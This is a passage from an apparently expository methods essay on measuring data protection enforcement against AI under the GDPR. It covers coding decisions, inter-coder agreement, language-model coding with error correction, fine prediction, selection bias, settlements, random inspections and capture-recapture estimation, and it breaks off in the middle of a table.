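AI cases provide the best evidence for this reply. Cross-Border Data Forum lists several in which a company changed its conduct although no fine remained in force. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. In June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on public posts by European users. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the same authority went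 to the Irish High Court over the use of posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. All three cases affected very large numbers of people, but none would count toward noyb's numerator.

But these are prominent cases against famous companies, so they are weak evidence about the other 98.7%. The reply would hold in general only if a good share of the cases without a fine ended in a reprimand, an order or a corrected practice. According to noyb, most of its own cases drag on for years and end in a settlement or a dismissal. The EDPB's report does not show how many cases ended in measures other than a fine, because its section on corrective powers lists all the measures but gives figures only for fines.

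The 1.3% is therefore a fair estimate of how often a registered case led to a fine within those six years, but a much weaker guide to how often authorities let a breach pass. Noyb also reports a survey in which 67.4% of data protection professionals said that a fine on their own company would make its managers take compliance more seriously. That is a reason to care about fines, but the survey measured expectations rather than how companies behaved. A fairer test would follow all the complaints received in one year until the authorities had closed them, and record every outcome. The cross-border register lists the outcomes of some cases, and researchers would have to read the decisions for the rest.

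## Coding the text of enforcement decisions

Written enforcement decisions usually explain what an organisation did wrong, how the authority learned of it, and whether an AI system was involved, which a count of fines leaves out. But the decisions are written in about two dozen languages, and each authority uses its own format. To compare more than a handful, researchers decide in advance which features to record, write rules for recognising each one, and apply the same rules to every text, producing a table with one row per decision.

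Social scientists call this procedure content analysis, and coding is its central step. *Systematic Content Analysis of Judicial Opinions* (Hall and Wright, 2008) explains how to apply it to court rulings, and *Coding Case Law for Public Health Law Evaluation* (Hall, 2023) is a later step-by-step guide. The method needs few changes for the decisions of data protection authorities, because they have much the same parts as a court judgment (facts, arguments, legal findings, outcome).

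Coding normally gives every decision equal weight. Luxembourg's €746 million decision against Amazon takes up one row, the same as a reprimand for a dental practice. The method is therefore poor at explaining a landmark case, but it is good at correcting impressions formed by reading only such cases. In one of Hall's examples, two researchers coded 440 American court decisions about milk standards over the 80 years from 1860 and concluded that judges had been more hostile to such public health laws than historians often recognise.

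### Choosing the decisions

The research question determines which decisions belong in the study. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often European data protection authorities act over the use of AI, what prompts them, and which measures they take. Ideally, the researcher would read every decision since 2018. If there are too many, Hall's options include a random sample, every fifth decision, or a fixed quota per country and year. Either way, the researcher records the databases, search terms and reasons for excluding cases, so that somebody else could assemble the same set. Since authorities do not publish everything, Hall advises wording the question to fit the available cases. Coding can answer, for example, what published decisions on AI contain.

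Searching for decisions by legal provision can miss relevant cases. The obvious provision for AI is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed more than 70 court judgments, authority decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions for the *FPF Report*. The Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* explains that the researchers found the protections in use went well beyond Article 22 and included detailed transparency duties and the general principle of fairness.

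Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank more than €650,000 over software that classified customers' emotions. It concluded early on that the software made no decisions itself, because employees acted on the results, so it never assessed the case under Article 22 of the GDPR. A researcher who collected only breaches of Article 22 would miss this case, even though it clearly involved AI.

Leaving out the courts also means missing relevant cases. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that few GDPR cases about the workplace touch on Article 22 and that those few mostly concern platform companies. In Italy, the data protection authority investigated and fined the delivery companies Glovo and Deliveroo. Similar disputes with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in the Netherlands. A table of authority decisions would include the Italian cases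 but not the Dutch ones, although both sets of cases tested the same rules.

Mazur, in *What should be the role of DPAs in enforcing the EU AI Act?*, reports on a study of how active data protection authorities have been on AI. It found that most had already enforced data protection rules in cases about automated decision-making. Mazur, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, argues that this makes them well suited to overseeing high-risk systems under the AI Act. The finding supports a modest version of that argument, because an authority counts as experienced on this measure whether it has handled one case or dozens. To compare experience, researchers need to count each authority's cases, using the same definition of an automated decision throughout.

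The researcher also has to choose the unit of analysis, which is what each row of the dataset represents. Italy issued a provisional order against Luka, the maker of Replika, and later fined it, which could be recorded as two documents, one case or several breaches. Counting documents would include Luka twice, while counting breaches would give extra weight to authorities that list every article they can. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) handled a related problem in *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* by merging cases that shared a decision document and adding up the fines.

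### Writing the codebook

The codebook lists each feature, the values it can take and the rule for choosing between them. Four entries for a study of AI cases might look like this.

| Feature | Values | Rule | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system involved | Yes; no; unclear | "Yes" if the authority describes software that learned from data how to score, predict, classify or generate. "Unclear" if it mentions only "algorithms" or "automation" | A lender's algorithm that refuses applicants and may be a fixed list of rules |
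| Duty breached | Article numbers, as many as apply | Record an article only if the authority found a breach of it | The authority discusses an article and leaves the point open |
| Trigger | Complaint; own initiative; report by the organisation itself; press; other; not stated | Record the earliest event in the decision, and later ones in a second column | The authority opens an inquiry "on its own initiative" after 50 complaints |
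| Measure | A yes/no column each for warning, reprimand, order, ban and fine | Record every measure in the document, with the original amount of any fine | A court halves the fine a year later |

The first entry is the hardest to code, because an authority can often decide that a company broke the GDPR without establishing how its software works. In the Hamburg case about refused credit card applications, the company broke the law by failing to explain the refusals properly to customers who asked for reasons. That would have been a breach whether the company used a trained model or a simple rule about income. "Unclear" will therefore be a common value, and a careful study reports its totals with and without those cases.

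Hall recommends making the categories finer than the study will need, because a researcher can merge two categories later but cannot split one without rereading the texts. An American database of appeal rulings has nine categories for case outcomes alone. Categories should not overlap, "other" should cover rare cases, and a notes field should hold anything unusual. The researcher must also decide whether to record alleged facts or only those the authority has confirmed.

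Many systems assist human decision-makers without replacing them, according to *When is a decision automated*, an article on automated decision-making and fundamental rights, so a yes/no column for "automated decision" would fail for this reason too. A codebook can instead use a scale that separates cases where the software decides alone, cases where a person nearly always follows its output, and cases where a person treats that output as one factor among several.

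The legal definition of an automated decision has also shifted. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the ruling means a decision counts as automated if the final outcome rests decisively on the automated step, even when a person has both the formal and actual power to decide otherwise. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, adds that the ruling settled an old dispute by treating Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

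An authority that treated a credit score as preparation for a decision in 2021 might call the same score an automated decision in 2024. If coders copy the authority's label, their table will show a rise in automated decisions even if no lender changed anything. Coders can avoid this by recording what the software and the staff did in one column and the authority's legal label in another.

### Testing whether two coders agree

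Before coding the full set of decisions, two people code the same small batch without consulting each other. Their disagreements usually point to gaps in the codebook. The coders revise the codebook, test it again, and repeat the test once it is final.

Hall calls the choice of coders a dilemma. Researchers who code the decisions themselves may find what they hoped to find. Law students have no stake in the result, but they may miss the subtler points, and even trained coders make a surprising number of mistakes on things as simple as dates. Researchers who do their own coding should at least have an equally expert colleague code some of the decisions independently, and publish the level of agreement. Many teams instead discuss each disagreement until they reach a consensus, but that does not show that another team would have reached the same answers.

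When two coders read the same decisions and mark each one as AI-related or not, researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance.

| | Second coder: AI | Second coder: not AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: AI | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: not AI | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 decisions, an observed agreement of 0.85. Two people who marked decisions at random, but at these same overall rates, would also agree quite often. Both would choose "AI" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of cases and "not AI" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, for a chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the coders covered:

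kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Methodologists disagree about whether 0.625 is good enough. On one scale that Hall cites, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. By an older rule of thumb, 0.8 is good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, so 0.625 is too low even for those.

In the table, at least one coder marked 35 decisions as AI-related, and both marked only 20. The number of decisions that concern AI could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 35, depending on whose reading one trusts. Only a better coding rule, not later statistical analysis, will narrow that range.

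Percent agreement is especially misleading for rare features, and AI is still rare in GDPR decisions. Suppose two coders each read 100 decisions. Both mark 2 as AI-related and 93 as not, the first coder alone marks another 3 as AI-related, and the second alone marks another 2. They agree 95% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.42, because nearly all the agreement concerns decisions that obviously have nothing to do with AI. For the same reason, Hall warns against a single reliability figure for a whole codebook. High agreement on dates and article numbers can hide poor agreement on the feature that matters.

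If a feature fails the test, the researcher can retrain the coders, rewrite the rule, merge categories that the coders keep confusing, or drop the feature. Once the table is complete, counts may be enough, particularly if the table covers every relevant decision rather than a sample. Some researchers also use regression, or use fuzzy-set comparison to find combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. The more relationships they test, the more will look real by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 20 nonexistent relationships produces one false finding on average.

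### Coding with a language model

One person would need about a year to get through 4,000 decisions at half an hour each. Language models can read them far faster, and in their original languages. *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age* (Chau and Livermore, 2024) places this kind of work under "law as data", the statistical study of legal texts, as opposed to "law as code", which means writing legal rules that a computer can execute.

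The researcher gives the model the codebook as its instructions and one decision at a time, and asks for a value and the passage that supports it. A person can check the answer against the passage in seconds, and a simple program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the document. The steps of the older method still apply. People first code a batch by hand, and the researcher adjusts the instructions on one part of that batch and measures accuracy on a separate part. It also helps to use one version of the model throughout, because an update could change how it codes decisions without anybody noticing.

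Published accuracy figures for other legal tasks are of limited use here. A model that classifies American judgments well may not do as well on a Greek decision or a German press release, and it will probably find article numbers more reliably than it judges whether a scoring tool counts as AI. Famous cases can also inflate its measured accuracy, since its training data may include news coverage of Clearview or Replika, so the test batch should include plenty of obscure decisions. And if two lawyers reach a kappa of only 0.625 on a feature, some of the model's apparent errors will be cases on which the lawyers disagree.

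Researchers can use an imperfect model to code decisions if they measure its errors and correct for them. Suppose a model flags 300 of 4,000 decisions as AI-related. A person checks a random 100 of the flagged decisions and finds that 80 are AI-related, so about 240 of the 300 are. The person also checks a random 200 of the 3,700 unflagged decisions and finds that the model missed 4, or 2%, so it missed about 74 of the 3,700. The corrected estimate is 240 + 74 = 314 AI-related decisions.

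The raw count of 300 was close to the true number only because the errors nearly cancelled out. The model wrongly included about 60 decisions and missed about 74, so a list of AI cases made from the 300 flagged decisions would be one-fifth wrong and lack nearly a quarter of the real cases.

The corrected total is also less certain than it looks, because the estimate of missed cases depends on just four decisions. With 4 misses in 200, a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.8% to 5%, which means roughly 30 to 190 missed cases and a total of about 270 to 430. If the person checked 1,000 unflagged decisions and found 20 misses, the range for missed cases would shrink to about 50 to 115. Checking unflagged decisions is dull, since 98% of them have nothing to do with AI, but it is where extra hours of checking improve the estimate most.

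Comparisons between countries need a separate correction for each country. If two authorities have each issued 100 decisions about AI, and the model finds 90 from the first and 60 from the second, perhaps because the second writes more briefly, the first will appear 50% more active. A single correction for the whole set would not remove this false difference.

### Predicting fines from the text

Researchers began analyzing GDPR decisions by computer before language models were good enough for this work. In 2020, Ruohonen and Hjerppe, computer scientists at the University of Turku in Finland, asked whether software could predict the size of a fine. They took 154 decisions from the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, about 72% of the cases then in it, and translated them into English with Google Translate.

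The researchers gave the software 49 indicators, covering the articles cited, the year, the country and the organisation's sector, along with the frequencies of 4,189 words in the translated text. With so many more predictors than decisions, ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly but fail to predict new decisions, so they used three techniques that compress or shrink the predictors. They tested the predictions on the 20% of decisions, about 31, that they had held back.

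The best models were off by 1.3 to 1.5 on average, measured in natural logarithms of the fine, a performance Ruohonen and Hjerppe call decent. A typical prediction was therefore wrong by a factor of about four, so a €10,000 fine might be predicted as €2,500 or €40,000. Most fines in the sample were between about €400 and €163,000, so the predictions were somewhat informative, but not accurate enough for a company to budget for a fine.

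Decisions that cited the GDPR's article on security had a coefficient of 1.52, which Ruohonen and Hjerppe mistakenly interpret as fines about 1.5% higher. On a logarithmic scale, it means fines about 4.6 times as high. The security article still does not stand out from the others, whose coefficients vary widely, but its effect is substantial.

In the first study, the 49 indicators predicted fines slightly better than the words did. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, the pair's extended version with 294 decisions, found the opposite. Because the ranking reversed when the sample doubled, it is not reliable. The extended version also found that other indicators, including the country, gave better statistical evidence than the articles cited. This is consistent with the differences in national averages in the official statistics, but it does not show whether some authorities are stricter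 or supervise bigger companies.

The documents in both studies varied in quality. Hungary and Spain published long, rigorous decisions, while some authorities, including German ones, published short press releases. Ruohonen and Hjerppe had to drop Portugal's scanned files because their software could not read them. A two-paragraph press release may well leave out an AI system that the full decision described, so the codebook needs to distinguish "no" from "not stated". Comparisons between countries should report how often coders chose "not stated" for each.

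Translation also adds errors. Ruohonen and Hjerppe counted single words partly because machine translation largely ruled out methods that use the meaning of words in context. Legal terms are especially easy to mistranslate. The Spanish text of the GDPR uses *apercibimiento* for a reprimand, but general dictionaries often translate the word as "warning", which is a separate measure under the GDPR. A coder who works from an English translation could therefore record Spanish reprimands as warnings. Coding a measure by the number of the provision the authority relied on is safer, because the number is the same in every language.

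### Why organisations fail to delete data

Article 17 of the GDPR, known as the right to be forgotten, lets people ask an organisation to delete their data, with some exceptions. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) used enforcement decisions to find out what goes wrong with these requests. They started with the GDPRxiv corpus, which software collects from the authorities' websites. It contained 4,206 decisions from the GDPR's first five years, and they kept the 205 that cited Article 17.

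The team used open coding, which means developing categories from the data instead of starting with a fixed codebook. Sun, a doctoral student in computer science, noted the main reason or reasons for the failure in each decision and drew the categories from these notes. The team ended up with 15 named categories and five decisions that fitted none of them. The other two authors, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, independently coded a random 10% and found no meaningful differences. This is a weak check because 10% is only about 20 decisions, several of the categories contain five cases or fewer, and the team describes the agreement in words instead of reporting a kappa for each category.

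The main causes were mundane. In 54 cases the organisation never answered the request, and in 25 it took longer than the month the law allows. In another 78 it misjudged whether an exception applied, under the GDPR, some other law or both. In 17 it claimed to have deleted the data but had not. Purely technical causes were much rarer. In five cases the deletion did not reach every copy of the data, and in three the design of the database made deletion difficult.

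This ranking partly reflects what people can notice, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who gets no answer knows it after a month, but someone whose records survive in a forgotten backup will probably never find out. Finding few backup failures in the decisions is therefore weak evidence that backups are in order. Sun and colleagues also observe that no organisation in the set got into trouble for deleting too much, and they suggest that companies should lean towards deletion when in doubt. The same caution applies here, because a person who asks for deletion and gets it has no reason to complain, and members of the public who lose access to information seldom know that it existed.

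A decision can also cite an article without finding a breach of it. Sun and colleagues describe all 205 decisions as violations, but in one of them the Hungarian authority had simply told a law firm that the right belongs only to human beings. The categories also make AI cases hard to find. They group the company that could not identify all of a person's data in its training set with software bugs and wrongly set expiry dates. That grouping makes sense for engineers, but anyone studying AI would have to reread the decisions.

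About 55% of the 205 decisions ended in a warning or criticism with no fine, which supports the authorities' claim that they use their other powers. A database of fines would have left out all of these decisions. The figure does not show how often a complaint leads to any measure, because the set contains only cases that reached a decision.

The team then tested whether the categories could help to prevent later breaches. They coded the 40 decisions from the GDPR's sixth year that cited Article 17 and looked for an earlier decision with the same kind of failure. They found a close match for 32 and a partial match for eight, and no decision needed a new category. They conclude that organisations that had learned from the earlier cases could have avoided 80% of the later breaches entirely. The test shows that the same failures recur, but not that knowing about earlier cases would have prevented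 them. An organisation that ignores a request for months is unlikely to be doing so because it hasn't read old decisions. Coders who already have 15 categories in mind are also less likely to see a need for another.

### The reasons an authority gives

Sun and colleagues observe that decisions without a fine tended to involve a first offence, few affected people and an organisation that cooperated. The GDPR requires authorities to weigh these factors when they consider a fine, so an authority that has decided to be lenient will mention them whatever its real motive. An authority that lacked the staff to defend a fine in court, for instance, might still write about the company's helpful attitude. The pattern therefore does not show that cooperation keeps companies from being fined.

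Judges select the facts that support their ruling, so a statistical model that predicts rulings from those facts is partly predicting the ruling from itself, a problem Hall calls circularity. Oldfather, Bockhorst and Dimmer (2012), in *Triangulating Judicial Responsiveness*, likewise object that content analysis assumes without proof that judges report cases and their own reasoning accurately.

Omissions are harder to deal with than slanted facts. Hall gives the example of race in American court rulings, which judges usually mention only when they think it might be legally relevant. Researchers therefore cannot learn from rulings how many of the parties were white. Similarly, an authority that fines a shop for sending marketing emails without consent has no reason to add that a machine learning model picked the recipients. However well the coders agree, a count of AI-related decisions measures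 how often AI mattered to an authority's legal reasoning. Organisations that breached the GDPR may have been using AI far more often than that.

One remedy, suggested by Hall, is to compare two accounts of the same case, such as a trial court's and an appeal court's. For the GDPR, that could mean comparing a decision with the original complaint or the judgment on appeal. Another is to study only the reasoning: which arguments authorities use against AI companies, how these change over time, and whether one authority borrows them from another. These questions are about the text itself, so it does not matter whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

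### Enforcement that leaves few reasons to code

Coding depends on authorities explaining their decisions, and some enforcement comes with very little explanation. Since October 2019, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies have run four campaigns against privacy violations in mobile apps. Every month or two, officials pick a batch of apps, usually ones with many users, and have them tested, sometimes by private certification companies. They list offending apps in a public bulletin and give the providers a short deadline, typically five working days, to fix the problem. If a second review finds it remains, the app stores remove the app.

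By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and the stores had removed at least 3,000, or about one in a thousand. Removal is the last step, so this figure excludes providers who fixed their apps in time. European authorities have nothing on this scale. However, the ministry's public record consists mostly of 36 bulletins, each listing dozens or hundreds of apps.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, therefore coded interview transcripts instead. They interviewed 18 engineers and other technical staff who had worked on privacy compliance during the campaigns, and stopped recruiting when the last interviews produced no new codes. The researchers coded the transcripts independently, then met to compare and revise their codes. They grouped the final 875 codes into 22 sub-themes and four themes. Such a study shows the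 range of people's experiences but is not meant to measure how common each one is.

The interviews reveal differences in how app stores review apps that a researcher who coded only the bulletins would miss. Eight of the 18 interviewees had received conflicting reports on the same app from different stores, each of which tests against its own reading of the rules. Those readings also changed quickly. One engineer recalled that Bluetooth information began to count as personal data within a month of not counting. Interviewees also said that the stores check popular apps by hand but leave most others to automated tests, which miss violations that appear only after several steps in an app. A table made from the bulletins could therefore show large companies breaking the rules more often than small ones, and new kinds of violation spreading suddenly, partly because of how the stores reviewed apps.

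## Estimating the cases that never reach the published record

Any published record of enforcement, like the Chinese ministry's bulletins, can give a distorted picture of who breaks the rules, because the cases outsiders can see may differ systematically from the ones they cannot. Statisticians call this selection bias. Counting or coding the visible cases more carefully does not remove it, so researchers have to estimate what is missing or limit their claims to what the visible cases can support.

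### From breaches to published cases

A simple multiplication describes what happens between a breach and a published decision:

published cases = breaches × P(detected) × P(opened) × P(sanctioned) × P(published)

Each P is a share of the cases that got through the stage before. For example, P(opened) is the share of detected breaches for which the enforcer opens a case. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 GDPR breaches in a year, and their data protection authorities, A and B, handle them as follows.

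| Stage | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detected | 10%, or 100 | 40%, or 400 |
| Opened | 50%, or 50 | 50%, or 200 |
| Sanctioned | 40%, or 20 | 40%, or 80 |
| Published | 100%, or 20 | 20%, or 16 |

Authority B detects four times as many breaches as Authority A and imposes four times as many sanctions. But A publishes all its sanctions and B publishes only a fifth, so a count of published decisions makes A look slightly more active.

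Official totals, such as the EDPB's yearly table of fines, do not depend on which decisions are published. If all the sanctions were fines, the totals would correctly put B ahead by 80 to 20. But they would not show that B is better at finding breaches, because an authority that detected only 10% of breaches in a country with 4,000 of them would also impose 80 sanctions. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) illustrates the same difficulty with a division head who reports few violations of a company's code of conduct. The staff may be well behaved, or the division head may not be looking very hard.

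Trends in case numbers are just as ambiguous. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, a study of undiscovered price-fixing cartels, Ormosi (2011) points out that a rise in cases could mean the enforcer is detecting more cartels or deterring fewer. The formula also assumes that every sanctioned organisation broke the rules, but courts sometimes find that one did not.

### Breaches that nobody complains about

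The probabilities also differ between kinds of breach, so the published cases misrepresent the mix of breaches as well as their number. This distortion is probably worst at the detection stage, because an authority that waits for complaints learns only of breaches that somebody has noticed.

Suppose that 500 breaches are unanswered requests from people who want to see their data, and another 500 are unlawful uses of software to score customers. People complain about 20% of the unanswered requests but only 1% of the scoring, because few customers know it happens. The authority receives 100 complaints about requests and five about scoring. If it opens and sanctions cases at the same rates as the authorities in the table and publishes them all, the record will contain 20 decisions on requests and one on scoring. Even if a researcher codes all 21 decisions correctly, scoring will appear to make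 up about 5% of breaches, when it makes up half.

AI makes harm harder to notice even where people know that an organisation uses it. Bias in a hiring tool is a pattern across many decisions, so a rejected applicant cannot see it. No individual could have noticed the gap between white and Black applicants in the worked example in New York's rules. Campaign groups can sometimes uncover such patterns by pooling many people's experiences, but they choose their own targets, often famous companies.

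Databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm from any source, not just complaints, but most of the reports come from the news. A harm that no customer notices is unlikely to reach a journalist. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what listed companies had told investors about AI risks, acknowledges that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* likewise says that the monitor's incidents are probably only a subset of the world's total.

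### Cases that settle

Breaches that an enforcer knows about can still drop out of the record when the two sides settle. Legal scholars have studied this mainly in civil courts, where most of the argument goes back to *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984). Priest and Klein argued that disputes that go to trial are not a representative sample of all disputes, because parties settle some kinds more readily than others.

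In their model, each dispute has a position on a line that shows how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each misjudges the position of the dispute a little. They go to trial only if

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

where P<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, P<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the total cost of a trial to both sides, S is the total cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If a trial would cost €20,000 more than a settlement and €100,000 is at stake, the two estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points.

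Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, use an example to show why close cases go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff expects to win half the time. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%, and this 34-point gap makes a trial likely. If both estimates move two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the plaintiff's falls to about 2% and the defendant's to 0.1%, and they settle because the gap is so small. Priest and Klein therefore predicted that, as both sides got better at judging cases, plaintiffs would win about 50% of trials whatever the law said.

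That prediction made the article famous, but most later models do not support it, and nearly all studies of actual trials find a different win rate. Later research gives much more support to the broader claim about selection. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. One exception is a study of New York City cases in which the lawyers worked for a share of the proceeds. It found almost no difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trial awards.

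The theory applies only partly to regulators. A data protection authority can impose a fine without a court's permission, so a case can end in a published decision even when both sides agree about the law. The stakes are also unequal. A company may lose millions of euros, while the officials who impose the fine do not keep the money, although they may care a great deal about setting a precedent. Priest and Klein expected the side with more at stake to win more often, but the evidence for this is weak, and a researcher would struggle to measure how much an authority values a precedent.

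Differences in information probably matter more. A company usually knows far more about its own software than the authority does. Klerman and Lee explain that when defendants are the better-informed side, those who expect to lose tend to settle and those with a good defence fight on. By that logic, companies in plain breach of the GDPR would fix the problem quietly, and the published decisions would mostly concern arguable points. The decisions on deletion requests that Sun and colleagues coded do not fit this well. In more than a quarter of them, the organisation had never answered the request, which is a clear breach. Authorities with few staff may prefer cases they are certain to win, which would push the published record towards clear breaches.

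The theory fits court appeals against fines much better, because a company does weigh its chances with a judge before appealing. The companies that appeal are not a random sample of those fined, so the annulments of the Amazon and OpenAI fines are poor evidence about the many fines that nobody challenged. Priest and Klein went further and thought that researchers could learn nothing about the law from win rates. Klerman and Lee reject this, partly because far fewer cases settle than Priest and Klein believed. About two-thirds settle in the United States, and often 20% or fewer elsewhere. A researcher could therefore learn something from a sudden rise in the share of fines that courts annul, provided that companies had not also changed which fines they appealed.

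### Random inspections

The most direct remedy for complaint bias is to inspect organisations at random. The share of inspected organisations in breach then estimates the share in the whole population, including those nobody has complained about.

Until 2007, Norway's environmental agency considered audits under its rules on hazardous substances in manufactured goods only when outsiders sent in tips. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) describes an experiment with a new system, on which Telle advised the agency. The agency used customs records to list the roughly 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys, electronics and construction products from Asia. Officials grouped the firms by type, size and potential harm, then drew firms at random within each group, with extra draws from some groups that they considered riskier. Officials visited some firms and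 filled in a form about their products and their knowledge of the rules. Other firms filled in the same form themselves.

The agency carried out 534 audits over three rounds, of which 114 were visits. Officials found at least one violation in 54% of the visits but in only 30% of the self-audits. Since chance decided which firms got a visit, real compliance should have been about the same in both groups. The self-audits therefore exposed about 44% fewer violators than visits would have. (Telle says 80% fewer, but that figure is how many more the visits found.)

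The 54% violation rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It also does not apply exactly to all 2,000 importers, because the agency drew more firms from riskier groups and audited some firms again after a year. Even a rate well below 54% would mean hundreds of violators in a field where the agency had relied on tips and barely enforced the rules.

The gap between the two kinds of audit is also a reason to distrust self-reporting. Visits to a few randomly chosen EU institutions would have been a better test than the European Data Protection Supervisor's request that institutions look for banned AI practices themselves. American records of police killings show a similar problem. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) compares counties where law enforcement can certify the cause of death with similar neighbouring counties, and reports 46% more underreported killings where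 the police had that power.

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how strongly inspections affect the record. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project. Each of the 481 plants was assigned at least one extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator went on choosing its own inspections as before.

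Duflo and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that the regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect the plants in the extra-inspection group and to cite them for breaking pollution limits. The plants' actual compliance improved only slightly. A researcher who had only the citations would have thought these plants were the dirtier half of the sample, when in fact inspectors had visited them more often.

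However, the extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose for itself. The regulator had inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a simulation that inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An enforcer that cares about results therefore has good reason to refuse a researcher's request for random inspections. Making only a small share of inspections random would give up less of the pollution reduction, and would also show the enforcer whether its suspicions were right.

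For AI rules, the hardest part of random inspection may be getting a list of companies to sample. Customs records identified Norway's importers, but nobody has a list of companies that use software to rank job applicants, and even in New York City nobody knows how many employers the hiring law covers. An authority could sample from a broader list, such as all banks or all large employers, and ask each company it selects whether it uses such software. This depends on honest answers, and many inspections would find no relevant software. Measuring rare breaches also requires large samples. If inspectors visit 100 companies and find five in breach, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%.

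### Estimating what inspectors miss

Even a random inspection finds only what the inspector notices. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method for estimating the rest, which gave its name to Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*. Let *p* be the probability that an organisation is in breach and *q* the probability that an inspector notices a breach that exists. The results of inspections then have these probabilities:

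P(inspector reports a breach) = *p* × *q*

P(inspector reports nothing) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × (1 − *q*)

A clean report can mean that there was no breach or that the inspector missed one. The method lets the probability of a breach, *p*, depend on features of the organisation, such as its size, and the probability of detecting a breach, *q*, depend on features of the inspection, such as who carried it out. It then finds the values that make the actual reports most likely.

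Suppose Anna and Ben, two case officers at the same authority, each inspect 200 companies drawn at random from the same list. Anna reports breaches at 60 of them (30%) and Ben at 30 (15%). Since the companies are alike, Ben must be noticing about half as many breaches as Anna. But if Anna notices everything, 30% of companies are in breach, and if she notices only half, 60% are. The data fit both possibilities equally well. The model can distinguish them only with further assumptions, such as a particular mathematical form for how the breach and detection rates vary.

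*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applies a refined version of the method to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985, allowing for examiners who find only part of the missing income. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers. The average examiner found about half of the evasion, so the true total was roughly double what the audits had uncovered. For 1985, the estimated ratio of total to detected evasion was 1.96, with a 90% interval from about 1.5 to 2.5. Feinstein warns that the absolute detection rates should be treated with caution, for the same reason that Anna's and Ben's reports fit two very different breach rates.

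The method also assumes that examiners never report evasion that did not happen, which is safer to assume for undeclared income than for breaches of a vague rule, such as the GDPR's requirement of fairness. A researcher would need the authority's internal files, because published decisions leave out the inspections that found nothing and often don't name the case officer. If the authority picked its cases from complaints, the estimate would cover only the kinds of organisation that attract complaints.

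### Two lists of the same cases

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. Researchers trap some animals, mark and release them, and then see what proportion of a second catch is already marked. Enforcement databases can take the place of the two catches. Suppose that a law firm's database contains 200 cases about AI, a campaign group's contains 150, and 100 cases appear in both. The law firm has two-thirds of the campaign group's cases. If it also has two-thirds of all cases, there must be 300 in all. The general formula is

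estimated total = (cases on one list × cases on the other) / cases on both = (200 × 150) / 100 = 300

The two lists together contain 250 different cases, so the estimate implies that both collectors missed 50.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The population must not change between the two lists, so both should cover the same countries and years. Every case must have the same nonzero chance of being recorded, and appearing on one list must not affect its chance of appearing on the other. The researcher must also match the lists without mistakes, which is difficult when an authority hides the company's name, as Croatia's does. If the researcher recognised only 80 of the 100 shared cases, the estimate would rise to 375.

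Differences in how well known the cases are cause a much bigger problem. In the invented example below, both collectors find almost all the famous cases and few of the obscure ones.

| Kind of case | True total | Law firm's list | Campaign group's list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
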